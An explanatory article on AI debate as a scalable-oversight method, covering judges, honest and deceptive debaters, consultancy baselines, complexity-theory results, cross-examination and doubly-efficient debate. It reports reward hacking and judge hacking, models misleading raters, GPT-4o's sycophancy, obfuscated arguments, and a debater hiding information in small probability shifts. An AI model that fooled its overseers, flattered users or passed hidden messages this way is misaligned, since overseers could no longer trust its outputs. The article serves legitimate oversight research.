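# Judging between an honest and a deceptive witness in AI oversight

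## A judge, an honest party and a deceptive party

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system whose work the supervisor could not have done and may be unable to check. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), the requirement is that an overseer of limited ability evaluate and steer a more capable system with far fewer resources than the system uses, by a method that stays reliable even where the overseer cannot reproduce the system's reasoning. In one group of proposals, two AI systems debate before a judge who knows less than either. One argues for the correct answer and the other for a wrong one, and the judge has to work out which is which. Proponents hope that each system will expose weaknesses in the other's case that the judge would have missed.

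The need for such a setup comes from how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a system's outputs, developers usually fit a second model to predict those ratings, and training then adjusts the system until its outputs score well. The reward therefore depends on the raters' approval, which is a fair stand-in for quality as long as they can tell good work from bad. Once they can't, training favours whatever looks right to them. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early case in which a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers already knew what had gone wrong, so they could fix it by drawing thick white lines in the scene to help the raters judge depth. A similar fix is much harder to arrange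 for the work of an autonomous AI agent. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), even an expert would find such an agent's full output very difficult to judge directly.

The same pressure has affected a commercial product. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks likely contributed to the behavior.

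Solid experimental evidence took longer to arrive. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported that RLHF made a model's answers to reading questions about stories more convincing to time-pressed human raters. Approval rose by 6 to 9 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll then found serious faults in the code, which they described in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, an article on the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR. The training pipeline had cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues repaired one of the three set-ups and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% and the misleading pattern disappeared. They did not repeat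 the human study. They accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead, but dispute how far the 2024 experiment showed this happening in ordinary training.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner demonstration. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judging in place of human raters. They used the answer key only for measurement, not for training. When the model worked alone, the judge's approval kept rising even after the share of correct final answers had peaked and started to fall. The model had learned to win approval by exploiting the judge's errors, a failure known as judge hacking.

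### The three roles

Three-sided contests of this kind are older than the field of AI. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) described an "imitation game" with a man, a woman and an interrogator. The interrogator sits in a separate room, knows the other two only as X and Y, and has to say which is the woman. The man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly, while the woman tries to help. Turing thought her best strategy was probably to answer truthfully. She can add that she is the woman and that the interrogator should not listen to the man, but this "will avail nothing as the man can make similar remarks." Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's place, and the modern Turing test developed from that question.

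The remark about the woman's protest applies equally to AI oversight. An honest party gains nothing by announcing its honesty, because a liar can easily make the same announcement. It needs to offer something the liar cannot match. Turing's game allows little of this, since the interrogator cannot check an answer by, for example, measuring a player's hair. Oversight designs give the judge a limited ability to check claims, such as by reading a quoted passage or verifying one line of arithmetic, and try to use the contest to direct the judge to the right things to check.

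Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate for AI systems in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two parties argue for opposing answers, and each tries to win the judge's verdict. The judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, sees the question, the candidate answers and whatever the parties write. In experiments, researchers who already know the correct answer assign one party to defend it and the other to defend a wrong one, so "honest" and "deceptive" refer to the assigned positions. The two parties are often copies of a single model with different instructions, and the copy that defends a wrong answer to one question may defend the correct answer to the next. Outside experiments, nobody knows the correct answer, so nobody can label the parties.

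The scoring rules of Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, show what each participant has to gain. The judge states a probability for each of two answers and may extend the debate round by round. If p is the probability that the judge finally gives to the correct answer, and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue, then

judge's score = log₂(p) − 0.05t.

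A judge who ends at even odds without asking for another round scores −1. Ending at 90% on the correct answer scores about −0.15, and ending at 90% on the wrong one scores about −3.3, so false confidence is heavily penalized. Over many debates, a judge does best under this rule by reporting what he or she believes. Each party's score is the log₂ of the probability that the judge gives to that party's own answer, with no penalty for length. The formula doesn't reward a party for being right, so the honest party can do better only if the truth is easier to defend. Other versions are simpler. For example, Kenton and colleagues' 2026 experiment polls the judge model eight times and scores each side by its share of the vote, so a six-to-two vote gives one side 0.75 and the other 0.25.

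The judge does not know which party is honest, because knowing would settle the question before any argument. Designers also have to remove accidental clues to the roles. Turing wanted typewritten answers so that tone of voice would not help the interrogator. Michael and colleagues noticed that their dishonest debaters often took longer to write, so they held each speech until both were ready.

### One adviser or two

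To find out what the second party adds, researchers need a version without it. Michael and colleagues called theirs consultancy. The judge questions a single expert, the consultant, who argues for the correct answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half, and the judge does not know which. They meant it as a worst case of RLHF, where a rater also faces one system that may be wrong, but that system does not set out to deceive. They doubled the consultant's text allowance so that the judge would read about as much per round as with two experts. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in this kind of interaction.

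A conference schedule, an example that Zhang and colleagues use for a different purpose, can illustrate the arithmetic. Suppose that a schedule has to meet 20 requirements about speakers and rooms, that half of all schedules break exactly one of them, and that a lone adviser vouches for every schedule. An organiser who always believes the adviser, or never does, judges 50% of schedules correctly. An organiser with time to check one requirement, chosen at random, catches one in 20 of the bad schedules, which raises accuracy to 52.5%.

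A second adviser now argues that the schedule has a conflict and must say where. The organiser uses the one available check on that spot. If the schedule is good, the check shows that the accusation is false. If the schedule is bad and the second adviser has named the broken requirement, the check confirms it. The organiser reaches the right answer in both cases, with no more work than before.

That result assumes an accuser who always finds the fault. If the accuser finds it in a fraction q of the bad schedules, the organiser's accuracy is (1 + q)/2. This is 90% for q = 0.8, and 52.5% for an accuser who can only guess among the 20 requirements, the same as with no accuser. Accuracy also depends on the organiser's own competence. An organiser who misreads one check in ten would score 82% instead of 90%, and one whose checks are no better than coin flips would score 50% however good the advisers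 are. So the second adviser helps to the extent that it can locate the error and the judge can recognise the error once somebody points to it. Most of the disagreement about debate concerns one of these two conditions.

### Knowing more and reasoning better

A judge can be at a disadvantage in two ways, and experiments differ in which they reproduce. One is an information gap, where the parties can see evidence that the judge cannot. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, debaters read science-fiction stories averaging nearly 28,000 characters. The judge saw only their arguments and the short quotations they chose to reveal, which the interface marked as genuine. Because the stories were fiction, the judge was unlikely to know the answer beforehand. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) applied this setup to language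 models, with judges who lacked the text but were meant to be otherwise as capable as the debaters.

An information gap closes when somebody shows the judge the evidence. Michael and colleagues note that an endless debate could reveal the whole story and leave no gap to study, so they penalize judges 0.05 for each extra round.

A capability gap, where one participant reasons or persuades better than another, is harder to close than a gap in access to a text, because a judge may see every line of a proof and still fail to follow it. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only the gap in access, and that their result may not extend to differences in reasoning and persuasion. To address this, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used nine sets of questions. In three of them, the parties had an article that the judge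 did not. In the other six, everyone had the same material, and the judge was typically a weaker model. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, also avoided hidden texts. They had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate scientific and technological developments before people without expertise in them, or before models that rank lower on benchmark leaderboards. Leaderboard rank is, as they admit, a rough measure of the gap, but it reflects persuasive skill as well as other abilities. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, added a gap in tools by giving a calculator to the arguing party but not to the judge.

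The two parties can also differ in strength. In the usual experiment, both are stronger than the judge but equal to each other, typically because they are copies of one model. Since their skill is equal, any extra success the honest party has in persuading the judge is a truth advantage, meaning it comes from defending the true answer.

The honest party's advantage may not be enough if the deceiver is stronger. In the schedule example, this corresponds to a low q, where the fault exists but the accuser cannot find it. Even two copies of one model might be this unevenly matched on a particular question, because inventing a plausible error and detecting one are different tasks.

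The opposite imbalance, with the honest party stronger than the deceiver, makes the method look better than it is. Developers train their models to be helpful and truthful, and Michael and colleagues suspect that this training partly explains why their AI consultants argued so poorly for wrong answers. A judge's success against a weak deceiver is little evidence of how the judge would do against a skilled one.

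### Deciding a case and training a model

The contest can help a judge decide whether to accept a particular answer from a model. It can also supply the reward signal for training a model, so that honesty becomes the best strategy. Irving and colleagues had training in mind, and they note that once it is over, the model can state its answer without a debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, evaluating debate mainly as a way of labelling answers with rewards and only secondarily as assistance to a human judge.

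Using a judge to advise on a single decision calls for different evidence than using one to train a system. In a single decision, a mistake affects only that decision. In training, the system faces the same judge repeatedly and moves toward whatever the judge rewards, so a rare mistake can become the main thing the system learns. A judge who is right nine times in ten may therefore be a useful adviser but a poor source of reward, if the system can easily produce the cases the judge gets wrong. Experiments that count correct verdicts without training the models directly test the first use. They are only a proxy for the second, as Kenton and colleagues said of their own experiments in 2024.

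### What to compare the judge with

A judge's accuracy means little without a baseline. The usual lower baseline is the accuracy of a judge who sees the question and the two answers but gets no help. If that judge is already right 80% of the time, a debate that raises accuracy to 82% has added little. The baseline also reveals whether a judge model was trained on the questions. Carro and colleagues make a similar comparison within the experiment by asking each judge for an answer before and after the debate.

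The upper comparison is the judge with full evidence, who reads the whole article and answers directly. If the judge scores 50% alone, 90% with the article and 80% after a debate, the debate has recovered three quarters of the difference between the first two scores. This upper comparison exists only where there is an information gap, because a judge who can already see everything has no further evidence to receive. Without a gap, the judge alone is also much harder to beat than under one, where almost any truthful excerpt from the article is better than none.

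Consultancy is also an easy baseline to beat. Kenton and colleagues made this point in 2024, noting that the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues add that beating it shows that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side on half of all questions. An alternative is open consultancy, in which the adviser chooses which answer to defend. But when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was free to choose on a sample of school mathematics problems, it picked the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so a judge who believed everything it said would have been right just as often without providing any oversight.

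Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues therefore measure the incentive that a method creates instead of the judge's accuracy. They plant a known deceiver: on questions with known answers, they instruct a model to argue once for the true answer and once for the false one, and compare how far the judge believes it each time. If the judge gives probability p₁ to the true answer when the model defends it, and p₀ to the false answer when the model defends that, the method's score is

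log(p₁) − log(p₀).

With p₁ = 0.8 and p₀ = 0.6, this comes to about 0.29, a modest reward for telling the truth. A judge who believes everything has p₁ = p₀ = 1 and rightly scores zero. In a debate where identical parties write simultaneously, swapping the roles leaves the judge with the same transcript, so the measure reduces to the judge's accuracy score. The measure is most useful for methods with a single adviser. Its main weakness, shared by nearly every experiment that assigns the roles, is that it assumes a model told to deceive does so about as well as one that deceives without being told.

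## Why the honest party should win a debate

Irving and colleagues based their 2018 proposal on the claim that, in a debate, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treated this as a hypothesis that experiments would have to test for each kind of question and judge. They also proved that the truth wins when the debaters and judge are idealized.

In the debate game that Irving and colleagues proposed, two parties choose their own answers, which may be the same, and then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The reward is zero-sum, so a party that spots a lie in its opponent's case gains by exposing it. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both parties when both act honestly, but saw two problems. Designers have no definition of honesty to build into the reward, and two parties with a common interest could settle on lies that are consistent with each other.

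Because the parties take turns, each can answer the other's last statement. In one example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening after Alice's reply would have picked Alaska for a bad reason, so the debate should run until one party has nothing left to say that it expects would change the judge's mind.

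Neither party has to list every consideration, such as beaches or summer temperatures. Alice also can't switch to Hawaii halfway through, since that would concede that Bob had won the argument over Alaska. The debate stays short because it follows a single line of objection and reply, though there may be an enormous number of possible arguments. Irving and colleagues compare this with the board game Go. A novice can't tell whether a champion's opening move was good, but can count the score after an equally strong opponent has tried to exploit it.

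### Checking a sum in ten rounds

A long addition shows why a single line of argument can be enough. Suppose a judge wants the sum of 1,024 whole numbers but has time to look at only one. The true sum is 51,200. The deceptive party claims 51,207, and the honest party disputes it.

The deceptive party must now give a sum for each half of the list. Its two figures have to add up to 51,207, or the judge will see the contradiction. The true half-sums are 25,610 and 25,590, so at least one of the deceptive party's figures must be false. Suppose it claims 25,610 and 25,597. The honest party picks the second half, and the debate continues on that half only. The deceptive party then has to split 25,597 between two blocks of 256 numbers. It might try to spread the error of 7 by claiming 12,804 and 12,793, where the truth is 12,800 and 12,790. Both figures are false, so the honest party can attack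 either one, and it picks the first.

Each round halves the disputed block, from 1,024 numbers to 512, then 256, and so on down to 1. After ten rounds, the deceptive party is committed to a value for a single number, say 41. The judge looks up that number, finds 37, and rules for the honest party. In total, the judge has done ten small additions and one lookup. A list of about a million numbers would need only ten more rounds.

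The honest party also wins when it makes the opening claim. If it gives the correct total and correct half-sums throughout, the debate ends at a correct claim about one number, whichever blocks its opponent challenges.

This argument requires the honest party to know which half is wrong. If the whole error sits in one number and the honest party can only guess, its chance of guessing right ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024. The judge could do as well by checking a number at random. The judge's final check also has to be precise. If the list held measurements instead of whole numbers, a deceptive party could spread an error of 7 evenly over it, leaving about 0.007 on each item, and a judge who reads to the nearest tenth would miss it.

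### From sums to PSPACE

Irving and colleagues used the same halving to count prime numbers. The judge only adds and subtracts as the dispute narrows, then tests whether one number is prime, which a computer can do quickly. There are about 10³⁰ numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰, but the debate over how many of them are prime takes about a hundred rounds.

Complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them, makes it possible to say how far this extends. A problem is in the class P if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as n² or n³. It is in PSPACE if some algorithm solves it with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. Counting primes one by one is an example, because a computer needs little memory to keep a running count, even if the counting takes an extremely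 long time. Every problem in P is also in PSPACE (Quanta Magazine, 2025), and complexity theorists generally expect PSPACE to be much larger. If the two classes were the same, a polynomial-time judge could solve every problem in PSPACE without a debate.

Let H be the judge's procedure, which takes a question q and whatever the parties have written, and returns yes or no in polynomial time. With no help, the judge computes H(q) and can answer the questions in P. If one party may write a statement x, the answer is yes when

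∃x H(q, x),

that is, when there is some x that the judge accepts. This gives the class NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as a sudoku puzzle. If an opponent may reply with y, the condition becomes

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y),

so the first party needs a statement that survives every possible reply. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". Irving and colleagues' theorem covers debates whose number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question. For any problem in PSPACE, a designer can choose a polynomial-time judge such that optimal play in a debate of this kind gives the right answer. The proof takes two lines, because a textbook result already states that every PSPACE problem can take this alternating form. Whichever answer is true, the party defending it has a winning reply at every turn.

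"Optimal" play here means following a strategy that wins whenever a win is possible, whatever the opponent does. The parties are also "unbounded", meaning they can use unlimited computation to find such a strategy. In the prime-counting debate, the honest party must know the exact count for every range that comes up. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, identify this as a major limitation, since an honest party may need an exponential number of steps to win. With bounded parties, a deceiver may build an argument whose flaw the honest party can't find. In the theorem, the designer can also fit the judge to the problem, and the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and did not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE.

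Halving also has trouble with chance events. Suppose a deceptive party claims that ten coin tosses all came up heads. Each toss is plausible on its own, so a judge who checks one finds nothing wrong, yet the whole sequence has a probability of 1 in 1,024. Irving and colleagues pointed out this problem for simulations that involve randomness and left the search for a natural remedy open.

Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only the verdict. A party can usually win in many ways and can choose among them for its own reasons. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* models a debater who reports a long series of probabilities and shifts each one by too little for an opponent to challenge successfully. These shifts can convey information about an unrelated matter, and the total information conveyed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds while the judge still reaches the correct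 verdict.

### The 2018 image experiment

The proposal came with one small experiment, now mainly of historical interest. It used MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. Two players saw the whole image and the judge did not. One player claimed the correct digit and the other a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels from the pen strokes, up to a total of four or six. They could not misreport a pixel, but the deceptive player could pick pixels that made the image look like another digit. The judge was a small neural network trained beforehand to recognise digits from a few random pixels. The players were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move and could consult the judge during the search.

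| Pixels revealed | Judge with random pixels | Debate, deceiver names its digit first | Debate, any wrong digit counts for the deceiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

The first column of percentages gives the judge's accuracy, and the other two give how often the honest player won. When the deceiver had to commit to a digit, the researchers played the game against each of the nine wrong digits and counted the image as lost if any of them won. Commitment still helped the honest player a lot, because a deceiver that has named its digit cannot switch to another one that better fits the pixels already revealed. Most of the successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues thought this was probably because players could reveal only pixels from the strokes. Under that rule, an honest player could not refute an 8 by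 showing a blank spot where an 8 would have a line.

The experiment tested a gap in information between the judge and the debaters, and the judge might have recognised the digit easily from the full image. It also compared debate with showing the judge random pixels, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the contest and how much came from a well-informed player choosing some of the pixels.

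Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, modeled this game mathematically. The parties reveal true features of the world one at a time, and a judge who reasons perfectly updates on each one. If each party can make N statements and the answer depends on at most N features, the true answer wins, because either party can reveal everything relevant by itself. With fewer statements, the true answer is no longer guaranteed to win. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of 1,024 switches are on, and each switch is equally likely to be on or off. A judge who has seen 1,023 of them still has only a 50% chance of answering correctly. If the parties could instead make claims about whole blocks of switches, they could settle the question in ten rounds by halving the disputed block each round. Such claims may be false, but the opponent can challenge them.

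Irving and colleagues tried a version with claims on a prototype website, where two people argued in ordinary language over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. Each could reveal a single pixel. If Alice said a spot was green and Bob did not use his pixel to show otherwise, he in effect conceded the point. Irving and colleagues found lying extremely difficult in informal play but did not test this formally.

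### Earlier work on rival advocates

The mathematics behind the theorem is older than the proposal. *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (Feigenbaum, 1998) describes a model by Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer in which two players with unlimited computing power argue for opposite answers before a polynomial-time referee. Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer proved that this model decides exactly the problems in PSPACE.

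Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian studied a version with private conversations in 1997. *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* (Gutoski and Watrous, 2004) defines these refereed games as ones in which a yes-prover and a no-prover each exchange messages with the judge, and neither sees what the other has said. The judge can decide every problem in PSPACE when each prover takes just one turn, at the same time as the other, whereas an open debate may take many turns. With polynomially many turns, the judge can decide every problem in EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. Privacy helps the judge because neither prover can fit its story to the other's answers.

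Another result from this period casts doubt on the need for a second party in debate. Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund and colleagues, proved that one unbounded prover can convince a polynomial-time judge of the answer to any PSPACE problem if the judge asks suitable random questions. In Feigenbaum's account, random moves can replace the strategic opponent without any loss of power. The PSPACE theorem therefore doesn't show that debate is better than questioning one party. The best argument for a rival comes from a 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues. Single-prover methods need a problem with an exact mathematical definition, and their theorems fail once the calculation includes answers from a black box. Human judgement is such a black box, because a program can ask a person for an opinion but has no formula for the answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed that a judge can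 still verify many such calculations efficiently with competing parties.

Economists approached the question through the parties' motives. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) studies parties who want to influence a decision and can withhold facts but not forge them. Suppose a house seller has an inspection report and can withhold it. A shrewd buyer takes silence about the roof as bad news, so a seller with a sound roof shows the report and the buyer needs no second source. A naive buyer infers nothing from the silence and overpays. A rival who profits from publishing the report would protect the naive buyer.

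Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between the parties does not generally make up for a decision maker's lack of sophistication or information, but it can when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica restate one condition for all the facts to come out: whatever the facts are, some party must want them known. A debate over two answers is meant to meet this condition by always giving the true answer a defender.

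A language model can easily forge evidence unless the rules let the judge verify quotations or calculations. *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) allows parties to misreport, with a penalty that grows with the size of the lie. In its model, the only arrangement that is efficient, resistant to collusion and minimal is to consult parties with opposed interests in public, one after another. Irving and colleagues' debate uses the same format, but it doesn't automatically impose a larger penalty for a bigger lie.

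### How much the judge has to read

Judging a debate in polynomial time may still take far longer than a person could manage. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) therefore asked how much the judge must read. They defined debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits of the question and transcript that a judge has to inspect, under rules that let the honest party always force the right verdict. The parties may write as much as they like.

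Their main method has one party write out every step of a calculation, while the other either accepts it or points to one faulty step. In a calculation of m elementary logical steps, the judge needs log₂(m) bits to read which step the accuser means. Three more bits give the step's result and its two inputs, which are enough to check it. The total is

log₂(m) + 3,

or 13 bits for a calculation of 1,024 steps.

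No method can do much better if the answer depends on every bit of the question. A judge who reads ℓ bits per debate can choose where to look next based on the bits already read. Each bit has two possible values, so across all possible debates the judge looks at fewer than 2^ℓ different places. If the question has n bits and 2^ℓ is smaller than n, the judge never reads some of the question's bits, and changing one of those could make the verdict wrong. So ℓ must be at least log₂(n).

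The paper's main theorem combines these bounds to show that a debate judge who reads a number of bits proportional to log n can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus a short set of hints that depends only on the question's length. So any question that debate can settle with a polynomial-time judge, it can also settle with a judge who reads very little.

For a question of a million bits, Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the minimum at around 20 queries, since log₂ of a million is 19.9. The upper bound depends on how long the original judge's calculation would have been. For a calculation of 10¹⁸ steps, it is about 63 bits, which is still tiny.

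Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995), in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, proved that a judge who reads a constant number of randomly chosen bits of a debate can decide any PSPACE problem with high probability, if the debaters use a suitable format. They counted only bits of the debate, not the bits of the question that the judge reads. The 2026 paper counts both and shows that a randomised judge still needs at least log₂(n) − 3 bits, so the two results are compatible.

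For human oversight, this means that the number of checks need not grow in proportion to the size of the work. The result is less informative about the hours required, because a person's check may involve reading a page of code or a disputed paragraph in a contract rather than a single bit. Part of the saving also comes from moving labour to the parties, which must write out and search the whole calculation. The 2026 theorem again assumes they have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as open problems whether the bound holds for debaters with limited computing power and whether debates between real language models follow it.

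### What the theorems assume about people

The proofs assume that a dispute can shrink to a step that the judge checks correctly, and that the honest party can always find the way there. They can't establish that a human judge will check that step correctly. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics that the judge has never studied. One debater says that the first mistake is in a particular lemma, and the debate narrows to a single inference about "free functors" and "left adjoints". A person might be able to check the logic of that inference without knowing what the terms mean. Experiments are needed to test whether people can do this reliably, and whether they can follow a hundred such steps.

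The judge's prior beliefs are another difficulty. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob's refutation may rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge rejects. The rules also require the judge to treat the refutation of one point as decisive, even if the same party has made another point that sounds convincing. Otherwise the parties would have to argue every branch of the dispute, and the debate would no longer be short. Human judges may find this rule unnatural, since many real decisions depend on weighing several pieces of weak evidence. Irving and colleagues were unsure whether people could judge debates over such evidence well.

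The second condition, that the honest party can find the winning reply, is an empirical claim about trained systems. The parties must be roughly equal in strength, and training must bring them close to optimal play. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle that could prevent this. Both systems learn to be honest, then lose the ability to catch lies because they no longer encounter them. One system then starts lying again and wins.

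If debate works, a judge's opinion should settle as the debate goes on. Researchers can easily test this by asking for the judge's opinion after each statement and checking whether it still swings at the end. A settled opinion can still be wrong, so they also need questions whose answers they know. Irving and colleagues expected that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' own capacity would limit debate, but they did not know whether people are above that threshold.

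## Cross-examination

A dispute can shrink to one checkable step only if each claim keeps its meaning throughout. A party that can redefine its terms may never have to defend a false statement. Suppose a city has added a bus route, and the deceptive party wants the judge to believe that "the bus service" makes a profit. It argues that the service earns £5 million a year and costs £4 million. The whole network earns £5 million but costs £7 million, and the new route costs £4 million but earns only £2 million, so each loses £2 million. But the deceptive party can say it meant the network when the honest party disputes the earnings, and the new route when the honest party disputes the costs.

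Here the honest party could explain the switch to the judge in a sentence or two. That gets harder when an argument depends on a dozen unfamiliar terms, each with several reasonable readings, and the judge has time for only a few paragraphs. Asking the deceptive party what it meant doesn't help much once it knows which figure the honest party is disputing, because it will pick the reading that suits it.

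Cross-examination removes that knowledge. The honest party asks separate copies of its opponent whether "the bus service" includes the old routes. These copies have seen the opening argument but none of the later exchange, so they can't tell which answer will help. If they consistently say yes, the honest party attacks the cost figure, and if they consistently say no, it attacks the earnings. If they disagree, it shows the judge the contradiction. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge reads only the answers that a party quotes.

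Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano introduced cross-examination in a 2020 write-up of debate research at OpenAI. They were responding to practice debates between people, in which the debater with the wrong answer often escaped by shifting the meaning of a phrase. A language model, unlike a human debater, is easy to copy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note in their 2023 paper that a developer can run the model several times, or delete the debate so far from its input before asking the question. Their formal definition lets both parties and the judge question independent copies of either party that cannot communicate with each other. It also lets the judge read only selected parts of the transcript.

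The honest party also has to answer questions. Its copies can agree by reporting the same facts, while a deceiver's copies have to invent the same story without consulting each other. But a deceiver may settle on a consistent story before the questioning starts, and honest copies may give different answers to a vague question. Consistent answers therefore establish what a party is claiming, but the honest party still has to find what is false in the deceiver's claims.

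In the idealized setting with unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP. NEXP, the exponential counterpart of NP, contains problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. Suppose a party says it has a valid timetable with more entries than any judge could read. Copies of that party asked about different entries have to answer as if reading from one fixed timetable, although nobody ever writes it out.

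### Checking a single line

It is unrealistic to assume that an honest party has unlimited computing power, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues looked for a protocol in which the honest party can win with modest resources, even against a deceiver with unlimited ones. The simplest version works like the method in their 2026 paper on the judge's reading. Party A writes out the whole computation. Party B then picks one line it says is faulty and lists the earlier lines that line depends on. The judge rules for A if the disputed line follows from those earlier lines, and for B otherwise.

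When A's answer is right, A can write out the true computation, and every line will pass. No correct sequence of steps ends in a wrong answer, so a deceptive A must write at least one line that doesn't follow from the lines before it, however much computing power it has. B finds that line by running the computation itself and looking for the first difference.

Some of the lines may depend on human judgement, such as whether a clause in a contract is fair. Let T be the number of steps in the computation and l the length of a question put to a person. The costs are

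each party: O(T log T),
judge: O(l log T),
human judgements: O(1),

where O(·) means that the cost grows no faster than in proportion to the quantity in brackets. O(1) is therefore a fixed number however long the computation is, and in this protocol it is at most one. The logarithm again comes from the number of bits needed to say which line is meant.

"Doubly-efficient debate" is so named because the honest party does little more work than it would need to solve the problem alone, and the judge does far less. The original theorem bounded only the judge's work.

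The simple protocol doesn't question any copies, because a complete written computation already fixes what A meant. It only requires that the judge be allowed to read selected parts of that computation. If the judge can't, Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead halve the dispute each round, and the judge has to read a snapshot of the computer's entire memory each time. The judge then does O(S log T) work, where S is the amount of memory the computation uses.

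The motivating example is a model that drafts laws or contracts, where a misplaced comma has cost companies and governments millions of dollars. Paying experts to read every draft would be too expensive. With this protocol, a person reads a few disputed sentences, however long the contract is. During training, the parties rely on their own predictions of what people would say, and a real person answers only the judge's question. After training, the developer still runs the debate but consults nobody and trusts A's output unless B objects, so the main safeguard is B's ability to spot errors.

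The guarantee covers only work that people could have checked by reading all of it. It also requires both parties to predict human judgement accurately and B to be able to redo the computation. If A offers a long argument whose faulty line B can't find, A wins with a false answer, a problem known as obfuscated arguments.

### When human answers vary

Different people may answer the same question differently, and one person's answer may change from day to day. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore also treat a human answer as a random draw, with some probability of "yes". Party A now has to state that probability at each step. In their example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. A reviews the studies, excludes one for a clear methodological flaw, and predicts that three quarters of people would agree about the flaw. If B objects, the judge puts the question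 to human raters, and A wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters.

If B does not object, the step needs a definite outcome before the debate can continue. The judge can't trust either party to draw the outcome alone, so they draw it together. Each obtains a random number between 0 and 1 from a separate copy of the other, and they add the two numbers and drop any whole part. The result is random as long as one of the two numbers is. The outcome is "yes" if the result is no larger than the probability A stated. They use separate copies because a party that had seen the other's number could choose its own to get the outcome it wanted.

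Small errors can add up over a long computation. Suppose a plan works only if 100 separate judgements all come out "yes". If each has a 99% chance of "yes" instead of 100%, the plan's chance of working falls to about 37%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues limit this sensitivity with a number K. If the probability of each human judgement changes by at most ε, the probability of the final answer may change by no more than about Kε. The plan with 100 judgements has a K of at least 63, while an answer that depends on the average of many judgements might have a K of 1.

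The number of human answers the judge needs now grows with K² instead of staying fixed. If K is constant, the number still doesn't depend on the length of the computation. If K grows at least as fast as the square root of T, the saving disappears. The protocol accepts a true claim at least 60% of the time and a false one at most 40% of the time. A majority vote over 101 independent runs would be right about 98% of the time.

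The number of human answers is fixed but can still be enormous. In the published protocol, the judge settles a challenge with 192d² log 100 human answers, where d is 150K rounded up. For K = 1, that is about 20 million answers to one question, because the judge has to detect an error of one part in 600 in A's stated probability. The theorem is about how the required work grows and isn't an estimate for a working system, but the number of answers would have to fall a great deal before anyone could run this protocol with human raters.

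Random variation is also a mild kind of human error. If most raters share a misconception, asking more raters won't correct it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate still works when the judge is reliably wrong about some questions.

### One model questions another

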